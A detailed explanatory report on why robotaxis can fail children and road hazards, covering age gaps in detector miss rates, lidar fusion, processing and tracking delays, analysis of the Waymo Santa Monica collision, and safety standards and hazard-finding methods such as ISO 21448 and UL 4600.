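Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, using eight detectors and four datasets of images recorded from vehicles in Europe and the United States. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. Only 591 of the 20,115 age labels were for children.

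On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, although the paper's summary describes it as "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the miss rate was 85 per cent higher for children than for adults. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

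The table shows five of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

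The detectors that missed the fewest people had the largest relative gaps between children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed about half as many children as CSP, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. It would still be the better choice for an operator, all else being equal. But Li and colleagues did not report false alarms, so a detector with a low miss rate in their test may also report more people who are not there.

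At night, the detectors missed 63 per cent of children and 38 per cent of adults, a gap of 25 points, compared with 22 by day. The overall gap of 20 points understates the difference at either time of day, because about 26 per cent of the adults but only 12 per cent of the children appeared in night images, where every detector did worse.

The evidence for rain is much weaker. Li and colleagues found that three detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, but the average gap was still about 22 percentage points. Every miss rate for children in rain was a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests those images included only about 20 children. With so few children, even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

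Li and colleagues also left out many of the hardest cases. They labelled only pedestrians who appeared at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, partly because it is hard to judge the age of a smaller or hidden figure. With the camera in the earlier example, a toddler appears that tall only within 28 m, compared with 57 m for an adult. The test would therefore exclude a toddler 34 m away, which is the stopping distance from 40 mph.

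In some of the misses, the detector may have noticed the child but misjudged the child's position. Researchers usually count a person as detected only if the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. The same position error reduces this overlap more for a child's smaller box. At 40 m, a sideways error of just over 4 pixels would make the toddler count as missed, compared with about 7 pixels for the adult. Such an error might not matter to a car, which would still brake for a person detected in roughly the right place.

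### Which postures and hidden body parts matter?

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight camera detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, on 194,909 pedestrians recorded in 31 European cities. The dataset labeled 17 points on each body, such as ankles and elbows, as visible or hidden. It had no age labels, so the results apply to children only indirectly.

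The miss rate rose most when pedestrians' legs were hidden. It was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when that joint was visible. The increase was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and noses. A car that hides someone's ankles often hides the knees too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hiding a single joint. But they suggest that detectors rely heavily on legs, which parked cars hide first.

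Detectors missed people who stood with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with open or bent legs, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with bent ones. This partly contradicts the idea that children are harder to detect because they move around more. Judging by posture alone, a running child should be easier to detect than one standing still at the kerb. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) similarly found that detectors missed standing, sitting and lying pedestrians more often than moving ones. Small children at play are more likely than adults to sit or lie in the road.

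Detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing the camera (by 3.0 percentage points) or facing away (by 6.3 points). Someone crossing in front of the car is usually seen from the side.

### How much of the gap is due to size?

A toddler at 20 m is as tall in the image as an adult at 40 m. If a detector missed both equally often, size in the image would explain why it misses children more often than adults at the same distance, and a camera with more pixels could close that gap. A higher miss rate for the toddler would have another cause, such as body proportions, posture or a lack of training examples.

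Neither Brandão nor Li and colleagues made this comparison. Both excluded the smallest figures, which removes part of the effect of size, but the remaining children could still be smaller in the images than the remaining adults. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. Size could explain why detectors miss children, but the same pattern would appear if they missed children for some other reason.

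One way to separate the causes is to fit the model

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b log h + ck

where p is the probability that the detector misses a person, h is the person's height in pixels, k is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the results. If c is close to zero, children are no harder to detect than adults of the same height in pixels. Li and colleagues have published their labels, so other researchers could try this, although 591 children may be too few for a precise answer.

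The published figures weakly suggest that size is not the only reason detectors miss children more often. Faster R-CNN missed 26 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults. If size were the only cause, it would also have missed 26 per cent of the adults whose heights in pixels matched the children's, so those adults could make up no more than a fifth of all adults. But small figures are common in such recordings. In the European data that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, 49 per cent of pedestrians taller than 60 pixels were shorter than 110. The evidence is inconclusive because Li and colleagues do not give the children's typical height, and most of the misses may be among the very smallest figures.

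Khoshkdahan and colleagues controlled for size in their study of posture by repeating their tests on people taller than 110 pixels. The average gaps for posture and direction changed by less than 1.5 points, so posture affects detection even when a person takes up plenty of pixels. Nobody appears to have published the same test for age.

### Detectors that use lidar

Lidar can help because it measures a person's position and real height directly. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* found that lidar detectors missed fewer pedestrians than camera detectors and that their performance dropped less with distance. But lidar detectors were more sensitive to the dimensions of the pedestrian's bounding box, which could make children harder to detect.

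*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) gives detectors separate scores for children and adults on nuScenes. Its latest version includes detectors from 2026. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people, reports people who are not there or mislabels them.

| Method | Sensors | Child score | Adult score |
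|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 3.9 | 50.3 |
| CenterPoint, improved | Lidar | 0.1 | 86.9 |
| CMT | Camera and lidar | 4.7 | 87.7 |
| Late fusion | Camera and lidar | 32.1 | 89.2 |

Labelling a child as an adult lowers the child score as much as missing the child completely, so CenterPoint may have detected more children than its score of 0.1 suggests. When the exact label did not matter, it detected 95.5 per cent of all pedestrians, but so few of them were children that it could have missed every child with little effect on that figure. The results therefore show that these detectors are poor at recognising children as children, but not how often they fail to detect them at all.

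Ma and colleagues propose late fusion, which runs separate camera and lidar detectors and combines their results. When the labels differ, it uses the camera's label and the lidar's position. This raised the child score to 32.1, still far below the adult score. Ma and colleagues suggest that cameras confuse a small child nearby with a tall adult farther away. Lidar measures the distance that would resolve this confusion, but late fusion still uses the camera's label whenever the two labels differ.

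The method's score also fell with distance, from 37.0 within 30 m to 1.5 beyond 30 m for children, and from 90.2 to 63.9 for adults. A car travelling at 40 mph needs more than 30 m to stop, and at that range the method almost never recognised a child. All the child scores are imprecise because the test recordings contain only about 19 children.

Another weakness is that the method discards camera detections that have no lidar detection in the same place. This removes false alarms, but the camera then cannot make up for a child whom the lidar missed. *FOMO-3D* (2026) describes a system in which the camera can propose objects on its own. In one example, it detected an adult whom a lidar detector had missed because the person was small and had few lidar points. The same approach could help with children, though it scored slightly lower than late fusion across all the rare classes in Ma and colleagues'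 comparison.

### Training on more children

The most direct remedy is to collect more images of children, but Brandão warned that this raises privacy problems and that some countries may restrict photography of children. Ma and colleagues added labelled camera images from elsewhere, which raised their average score for rare classes, including children and pushchairs, from 16.9 to 23.5. They did not choose the images to show children in particular, and they did not report the effect on the child score alone.

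Developers can instead give more weight to the children already in the training data. If 3 per cent of the people in the data are children, weighting each child about 32 times as heavily as an adult makes the two groups count equally. But if there are only 122 children, the network may memorise those children instead of learning what children look like in general. A related technique repeats recordings that contain rare objects and pastes copies of those objects into other scenes. Ma and colleagues report that it works well for moderately rare classes, such as bicycles, but not for classes with very few examples, such as pushchairs.

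They also trained detectors to give each object several labels at once, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that the network could apply what it learned from adults to children. This raised CenterPoint's score for pushchairs from 4.3 to 8.7 but left its child score at 0.1. Replacing an older camera detector with the best one in the late-fusion method raised the child score much more, from 16.7 to 32.1.

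Synthetic images can supply examples that are hard to photograph. *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026) describes software that pastes children into footage from a daycare centre and increases the training set from 2,289 images to 3,446. In 228 of the new images something partly hides the child, and in another 228 the edge of the image cuts the child off. Similar images of children behind parked cars could help train a robotaxi to detect them. But a daycare centre looks different from a street, and a network may learn to recognise the traces of pasting instead of the child.

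Developers can also search their recordings for unusual-looking people and have staff label those first. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) compared this with labelling additional pedestrians at random. Detectors did much worse on the rarest 5 per cent of pedestrians than on pedestrians overall, and labelling rare examples improved the results significantly more than labelling random ones. The software judged rarity by how unusual a pedestrian looked to the network, not by age, so this method would improve the detection of children only to the extent that they look unusual to the network.

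Further training can narrow one gap in a detector's performance without reducing its total misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a general YOLOv12 model on pedestrian images from city streets. With a detection threshold of 0.25, the increase in miss rate caused by a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points, but the overall miss rate rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent. With no threshold, the overall miss rate fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. Anyone who claims to have closed the gap for children should therefore report the miss rates for children and adults and the number of false alarms, all at the threshold the car uses.

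### From single images to a moving car

Brandão, Li and Khoshkdahan all tested public detectors on single camera images. A robotaxi records the same child many times as it approaches, using several cameras and usually lidar and radar. At 25 mph, a car with a camera taking ten images per second would record about 20 images between 40 m and 17 m from the child.

How much those extra images help depends on why the software misses children. If a miss rate of 44 per cent means that the detector misses each child in 44 per cent of images, and those misses are independent, the chance of missing a child in all 20 images is less than one in a million, and tracking would almost eliminate the problem. If the detector instead misses the same 44 per cent of children in every image, perhaps because of their posture or clothing, more images would not help. The truth is probably in between, since images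 taken a tenth of a second apart are very similar but the child looks larger as the car gets closer.

More computing also takes time, which can offset some of the time gained by better detection. Ma and colleagues' best method took 0.36 seconds per scan on a workstation graphics processor, and a car at 40 mph travels more than 6 m in that time. They had not optimised it for use on the road, and an operator could probably make it much faster.

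The published miss rates therefore cannot be used as estimates for Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. An operator's private training data may contain far more children than the public datasets, and its cars may have much better sensors. It would help if operators published the share of children their complete system fails to detect in time to brake, and the share of adults it misses at the same distances and speeds.

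## Why can a robotaxi hit a child that it has detected?

A robotaxi can hit a child it has detected because tracking, prediction or the choice of a response can still fail, and because the car keeps moving until the brakes act. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries. Waymo says its technology detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle.

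### From the first detection to the brakes

Driving software needs time to process each lidar scan. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in two widely used driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found that it grew with the number of objects the software detected. A street outside a school at drop-off time is therefore likely to be one of the slower scenes to process, because it is full of cars and people.

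A system that receives ten lidar scans a second has 100 milliseconds to process each one, and it drops any scan that takes longer. Pham and colleagues altered lidar recordings so that the detectors would report more objects. This added as much as 11.5 milliseconds to the average processing time and raised the percentage of dropped scans by 9 per cent, which caused significant errors in the predicted paths of other road users. At 17 mph, a car travels 9 cm in 11.5 milliseconds, but 76 cm in the tenth of a second lost to a dropped scan. The tests ran on a desktop computer, so the delays in a commercial robotaxi could be quite different.

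Tracking adds its own delay. To avoid false alarms, tracking software often requires several detections before it accepts a new object as real. Requiring three detections at ten scans a second adds 0.2 seconds. The software also needs several positions to estimate the object's speed. If each measured position is off by about 10 cm, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is off by about 1.4 m/s, as fast as many people walk. With five positions, the error falls to about 0.3 m/s. If the software briefly loses a child and then starts a new track, it has to begin this estimate again, much as Uber's software did each time it relabelled Elaine Herzberg.

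Even a perfect track shows only where the child has been, so the software must predict where the child will go. Suppose a child is walking along the pavement, 1.5 m from the path of a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph. If the software predicts that the child will keep walking as an adult would, the car may not slow down. If the child then turns and runs at 3 m/s, they reach the car's path in half a second. By then the car has moved 5.6 m and, with a reaction time of half a second, has only just begun to brake. Cruise's staff had warned of this kind of danger.

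A robotaxi can also keep moving towards someone it has detected because it predicts that the person won't cross. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him in one week as he crossed a street in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. An adult who sees the car isn't stopping will usually step back, but a small child may not.

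### Two accounts of the Santa Monica collision

Waymo first said that the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV". The car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

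The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on video from a school surveillance camera and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign beside the school. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, walked round its front and quickly crossed the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was coming the other way, so the Suburban stood between the car and the girl. She came from the Waymo car's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her near its front-right headlight.

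In both accounts a large SUV hid the girl, but the NTSB describes it as part of a queue and does not call it double-parked. This affects how foreseeable her appearance was, because a driver passing a line of stationary cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. has good reason to expect children to get out of them. But according to the police, she crossed away from the crossing guard and the crosswalk, which a driver might expect most children to use.

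The Waymo car also had unusually direct evidence that it was near a school, because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the building. It then turned left into the street where it hit the girl. The regulator's notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings, including whether it kept to the speed limits. The agency asked Waymo what caused the incident and requested documents on how Waymo's cars detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children. The spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by early September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published one since.

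### What the faster reaction was worth

Waymo's two figures can be checked against each other. If a driver sees a hazard at distance D and cannot stop in time, the speed of the impact is

vᵢ = √(v² − 2μg(D − vT))

where vᵢ is the impact speed, D is the distance from the car to the point of impact when the hazard comes into view, and v, T, μ and g are the speed, reaction time, friction coefficient and gravity from the stopping-distance formula. The formula applies when the driver has begun to brake before the impact.

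With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car slows from 17 to 6 mph over 3.7 m. If the Waymo car took half a second to react, it travelled another 3.8 m before braking, so it was about 7.5 m from the point of impact when the girl came into view. Under these assumptions, it needed 8.0 m to stop from 17 mph, about half a metre more than it had, even without a safety margin.

The assumed reaction time is consistent with where the car hit her. On these figures, the car hit her about 1.2 seconds after she appeared. A child moving at 2.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time, roughly the width of the car plus a 1 m gap between the car and the queue.

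A driver who hits the girl at 14 mph has braked for only 1.4 m, so they started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car did. If both braked harder, at 9 m/s², the difference would be slightly more than 0.2 seconds. An attentive person could easily be that much slower when a child appears without warning, so Waymo's comparison is plausible for two drivers travelling at the same speed. Many drivers would take longer than the 0.8 seconds the figures imply for the modelled human, and would hit her at close to 17 mph.

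The benefit is large for such a short time because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An impact at 6 mph has about 18 per cent of the energy of one at 14 mph. Even a small processing delay therefore matters. If the Waymo car had reacted a tenth of a second later, it would have hit the girl at about 9 mph instead of 6.

Outsiders cannot repeat Waymo's own calculation because the company's post does not state how far away the girl was when she appeared, how quickly the car reacted or what reaction time the model assumed. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the model represents an attentive, unimpaired driver. That is a demanding standard for reaction time, but Waymo appears to have assumed that this driver was travelling at the same speed as the car.

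### Would a careful driver have been going more slowly?

Critics object to that assumption. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* argues that a human driver would be appropriately cautious, knowing that children behave unpredictably near streets and that a double-parked SUV blocks the view. The table compares several drivers, assuming that the girl appears 7.5 m from the point of impact in every case.

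| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 0.5 s | 8.0 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | 0.5 s | 6.6 m | Stops 0.9 m short |
| Waymo car | 10 mph | 0.5 s | 3.7 m | Stops 3.8 m short |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.8 s | 10.3 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 0.8 s | 8.6 m | Hits her at 9 mph |
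| Attentive human | 13 mph | 0.8 s | 7.1 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Attentive human | 10 mph | 0.8 s | 5.0 m | Stops 2.5 m short |

The Waymo car's faster reaction had about the same effect as driving 3 mph slower. A human driver going about 14 mph would have hit the girl as hard as the Waymo car did. At 10 mph, even a driver who took 1.3 seconds to react would have stopped in time.

The Waymo car would also have avoided her at 15 mph. This is true for any reaction time, because the car was only half a metre short of stopping in time, and a lower speed shortens the distance travelled both before and during braking. She had almost crossed in front of the car, so it might also have missed her by arriving a moment later. But a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out, so the table cannot show what would have happened that morning.

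Both sides can therefore be right, since the car probably reacted faster than a person would have, and a slower car would probably have stopped. How fast careful people drive along that street at drop-off time is still unknown. Speed measurements from other school mornings would provide a fairer comparison than a model of a human driver who starts at the robotaxi's speed.

The published figures do not show whether the car was speeding before the collision, which happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) after the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. But the car began to brake roughly 8.5 m past the boundary, and it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at only 0.75 m/s². It had just turned a corner, so it may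 well have been accelerating. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

### Slowing down for people the car cannot see

A planner can treat the space behind a stopped vehicle as unknown instead of empty. A common approach is to place an imaginary person at the edge of each hidden area, assume how fast that person might step out, and limit the car's speed accordingly.

Imagine a robotaxi passing a row of stationary cars. A person who steps out from the row needs c/u seconds to reach the robotaxi's path, where c is the sideways gap between the row and the robotaxi, and u is the person's speed. To avoid hitting them with its front, the robotaxi must either pass in that time or stop before it reaches them. It can always do one or the other if

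v ≤ 2μg(c/u − T)

where v is the robotaxi's speed and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The table gives the highest such speed for a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7.

| Sideways gap | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 mph | None |
| 1.5 m | 18 mph | None |
| 2 m | 29 mph | 5 mph |

If a child runs out from a row of cars 1.5 m away or less, no speed is low enough to guarantee that the robotaxi can avoid a collision. The child could run into even a stationary car, although the injury would usually be much less severe. If the robotaxi passes 1.5 m from the cars instead of 1 m, its safe speed for someone walking out rises from 7 to 18 mph, but it may not have room to move over in a narrow street with oncoming traffic.

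A faster reaction raises all these limits. An operator can keep the car at the speed of a cautious human so that it stops sooner, or let it drive faster at the same level of risk. Driving faster gives up some of the safety advantage that Waymo claimed in Santa Monica.

Applying the running-child rule everywhere would make robotaxis impractically slow, because parked cars line so many city streets. A five-mile trip takes half an hour at an average of 10 mph, twice as long as at 20 mph. Very slow cars also hold up buses and ambulances, and impatient drivers behind them may overtake where they cannot see well.

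The car loses much less time if it slows down only where children are likely to appear. Driving 200 m past a school at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds about 18 seconds. A planner can decide where to slow down by multiplying the probability that someone will step out by the harm of hitting them at each possible speed, then weighing the result against the delay. If a child is 100 times more likely to step out from a queue outside a school at 8.30 am than from a row of parked cars at midnight, this calculation should produce a lower speed at the school.

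The software needs a reasonable estimate of the probability that a child is hidden nearby. It can get the location of a school from the map and the hour from the clock, and it can use the cameras to detect a crossing guard, open car doors and other children. A child classifier helps even with children who are out of sight, because several visible children suggest that there may be more behind the cars. But developers may underestimate the probability if they rely on driving data alone. Cruise, for example, had recorded very few encounters with children.

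Traffic law already has a strict rule of this kind for school buses. Drivers must not pass one that is stopped with its red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### The fallen toddler in Noe Valley

A child in plain view can also change what they are doing faster than a car updates its prediction. On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in Noe Valley, San Francisco, with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises his account and Waymo's, drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle.

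Fisher said that a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believed he had narrowly prevented the car from hitting her. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he said. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

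Neither side claims the car failed to detect the family. Fisher said the car appeared to have detected them both and had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. The two sides disagree about whether the car stopped for the girl or for the stroller.

A car travelling at 10 mph needs 3.7 m to stop, and one that has just left a stop sign may well be going slower, so the car could probably have stopped for the girl if its software responded to her. A fall could interfere with that response by turning a walking figure 85 cm tall into a low shape on the road, which a detector may miss or a tracker may mistake for a new object. The car's logs should show when it began to brake and when the stroller entered its path.

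Waymo said that the car had operated safely and that it was still working on how its cars signal their movements to pedestrians. A clearer signal might have reassured Fisher, but a parent whose child is lying in the road has only a second or two to decide whether to trust it.

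## How do operators find the situations they need to test?

Operators look for dangerous situations by listing hazards in advance and by searching recordings for situations that the software handled badly or had rarely encountered. An open trench is easy to list because every city digs up its streets, but a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle, like the one that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, is much harder to anticipate.

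### Listing hazards in advance

Engineers start by breaking the operational design domain (ODD) into parts such as the road, the weather and the people in it, and ask what could be dangerous about each part. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) provides a checklist for this, based on experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. Its entries for the road include ditches, floods, washed-out bridges and unmapped construction zones. It also covers glare, ice, construction crews, and children, who may not follow the rules of the road.

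Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, identifies hazards more mechanically. He pairs each element of the road environment with words such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding", then discards the pairs that make no sense. For example, "unsecured" and "manhole" give "unsecured open manhole", a negative obstacle that a developer can list even if no car has encountered one.

For each hazard, engineers then work out what each sensor would measure. The most worrying conditions weaken several sensors at once. For example, heavy rain at night puts drops on the camera lens and fills the hole with water, which reflects laser pulses away from the sensor.

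Operators can use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find bad decisions by the car, which a list of outside hazards does not cover. Analysts start from the car's actions and work out when it would be dangerous to do each one too early, too late, for too short a time or not at all. Applying this to stopping for a school bus identifies the failure that Waymo reported in 2025, when cars stopped but moved on too soon.

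### What the safety standards ask for

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by faults such as a broken circuit or a software bug. But a lidar with no faults can still miss a pit. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It calls the circumstances that set off such a failure "triggering conditions", and says these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

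The standard divides driving situations into four areas. The examples here imagine a car approaching a trench.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have confirmed that the car stops for a fenced trench by day. | Engineers know that the car misses an unfenced trench at night. |
| Unknown | The car would stop for a trench under a tarpaulin, but nobody has checked. | The car takes a water-filled trench for a puddle, and nobody has thought of it. |

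Analysis and testing turn unknown hazards into known ones, so engineers can improve the software or keep the car away from them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of situations in it, not their risk, so one common unknown hazard can matter more than a thousand rare ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure how many unknown hazards remain.

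A second standard, UL 4600, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. Koopman's company at the time, Edge Case Research, developed the standard with the safety organisation UL. The developer of the car has to consider each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and other topics, and argue that the risk is acceptable. For perception, the evidence must include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard.

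A developer can exclude a hazard from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that does not operate in snow. Its safety case still has to cover snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by showing that the car can stop safely in its lane and will rarely have to. Waymo had the same problem in Atlanta, where a road flooded before the weather service issued an alert.

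UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the argument once the cars are on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers monitor chosen measurements and act when one crosses its limit. Cruise's estimate of one entry into an empty pit a year could have served as such a limit. At that rate, two entries in three months would happen by chance less than 3 per cent of the time, so they would be a good reason to revisit the estimate.

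But UL Standards & Engagement says UL 4600 is voluntary and sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. A developer could follow it, estimate that a car will drive into a pit with people in it every four years, and argue that this is acceptable.

### Searching recordings from the fleet

A large fleet records far more driving than its staff could watch, so operators use software to pick out the moments that might matter.

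| What the software searches for | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Late detections and false alarms | Hazards the car never reacted to |
| Disagreement between sensors | A child whom the lidar detects and the camera does not | Hazards that every sensor misses |
| Disagreement between models | Objects that only a larger, slower network detects | Errors that both networks learned from the same data |
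| Human interventions | Bad decisions that did not end in a crash | Failures that the person did not notice |
| Rare objects | Unusual machinery, clothing or animals | Hazards that the software takes for ordinary road |

Pits are difficult to find this way. If a car passes an open trench in the next lane without detecting it, the car does not brake, no person intervenes and the sensor readings don't conflict. Engineers can partly solve this by using later measurements to check what the car detected earlier. A lidar that could place only one scan line on the trench from 34 m away may measure its walls clearly from 5 m. Software can then check whether the car had reported the trench while it still had room to stop.

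Searches for children work better, but they are biased. Suppose 1 per cent of recorded pedestrians are children, and a search tool finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly selecting 2 per cent of adults. Staff who check 1,000 of the people it selects will find about 310 children, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size. But the 10 per cent of children that the tool misses are probably the ones who look least like those it was trained on, and the operator needs those examples most.

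Crash records cover many companies' cars, but they include only hazards that have already caused a crash. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) began with 588 crash reports and found that the cases tended to cluster around a few causes. They added examples from news headlines and their own experience to cover rarer hazards, then tested their categories on another 117 reports.

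### Should Cruise have listed holes "from day one"?

Koopman argued that holes should have been on Cruise's hazard list "from day one". He thinks a company that trains its cars only on hazards they have already encountered will always face new ones. Operators reply that recordings of real driving reveal hazards that no list contains.

Koopman and Fratrik published their checklist before any of the incidents in this table, so it is a partial test of Koopman's argument.

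| Hazard | In the 2019 checklist? | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Yes | Waymo, San Antonio, 2026 |
| Construction zone missing from the map | Yes | Waymo, freeways, 2026 |
| Person directing traffic by hand | Yes | Waymo, May 2026 |
| Open construction pit | Only similar hazards, such as ditches and water-filled potholes | Cruise's documents, 2023; Baidu, Chongqing, 2025 |
| Fresh concrete | No | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 |
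| Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Only as unexpected movement by another vehicle | Waymo, Phoenix, 2023 |

Even this list, by an expert who considers holes an obvious hazard, does not name an open pit in the road. But Koopman and Fratrik expected the list to be incomplete, and an engineer who read "ditches" and "construction zones" could easily have added a pit. The towed pickup is better evidence for the operators, because an engineer might have listed a vehicle that moves unexpectedly without thinking of this combination of truck, angle and direction.

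Czarnecki's catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions. He found about 100 by combining words with elements of the road environment, and the rest by studying videos and images. This supports the operators' claim that recordings reveal hazards that a list omits. But the proportions depend on how finely he divided the hazards, and most of his material came from public sources such as dashcam videos, not from a robotaxi fleet. He argues that a single fleet's data is unlikely to cover the rare events that the much larger number of human drivers record.

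Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare hazard, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. A fleet would then meet one of these hazards about every million miles. After 200 million miles, about as far as Waymo's fleet has driven, it would have met only about 181 of the 1,000 kinds, and the next hazard it met would have an 82 per cent chance of being a new kind. Under these assumptions, Koopman is right that a fleet that learns only from the hazards it meets will miss most of them.

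The supply of hazards seems less endless when engineers group them. If the same 1,000 kinds fall into 50 equal categories, such as "hole in the road" or "vehicle moving in an unusual direction", the fleet will probably have encountered at least one example from about 49 of them. Czarnecki recommends building systems around broad categories for this reason. Grouping helps only if software that has learned to handle some examples in a category can also handle the others, and developers have to test whether it can.

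*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes two ways a dangerous situation can be unknown. It can involve something nobody has listed, or it can combine familiar things in a way nobody has considered. Operators need both methods partly because engineers can generate combinations systematically, but need recordings or a good imagination to find things nobody has listed.

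Koopman's argument is strong for holes, which are common and easy to foresee. But identifying a hazard does not by itself make a car safe. Cruise had identified the pits as a hazard and still kept operating its driverless cars.

### Turning "open pit" into a set of tests

"Open pit" is too vague to test, so engineers turn it into a scenario, a description of a traffic situation with details they can vary. They choose the details that could change the test result.

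| Variable | Five values to test |
|---|---|
| Length along the road | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m |
| Depth | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 2 and 3 m |
| Markers | None, one cone, a row with a gap, a full row, a barrier with a sign |
| Light | Noon, low sun ahead, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
| Rain | Dry, wet road, light rain, heavy rain, water in the pit |
| Approach speed | 15, 25, 30, 35 and 40 mph |

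Five values for each of six variables give 15,625 (5⁶) combinations. A seventh variable with five values raises the total to 78,125. That variable could describe a vehicle in front, which can hide the pit until the vehicle swerves. At 40 mph, a robotaxi following 1.5 seconds behind that vehicle has a gap of 27 m but needs 34 m to stop.

Some of these tests are redundant because a car can't see the bottom of a deep hole while it still has room to stop. At the stopping distance for any speed in the table, a car with sensors 2 m above the road can see less than 1 m down the hole's far wall, so pits 1, 2 and 3 m deep look the same. Testing only one of those depths reduces the number of perception tests from 15,625 to 9,375, although the depth still affects how badly a fall would injure someone.

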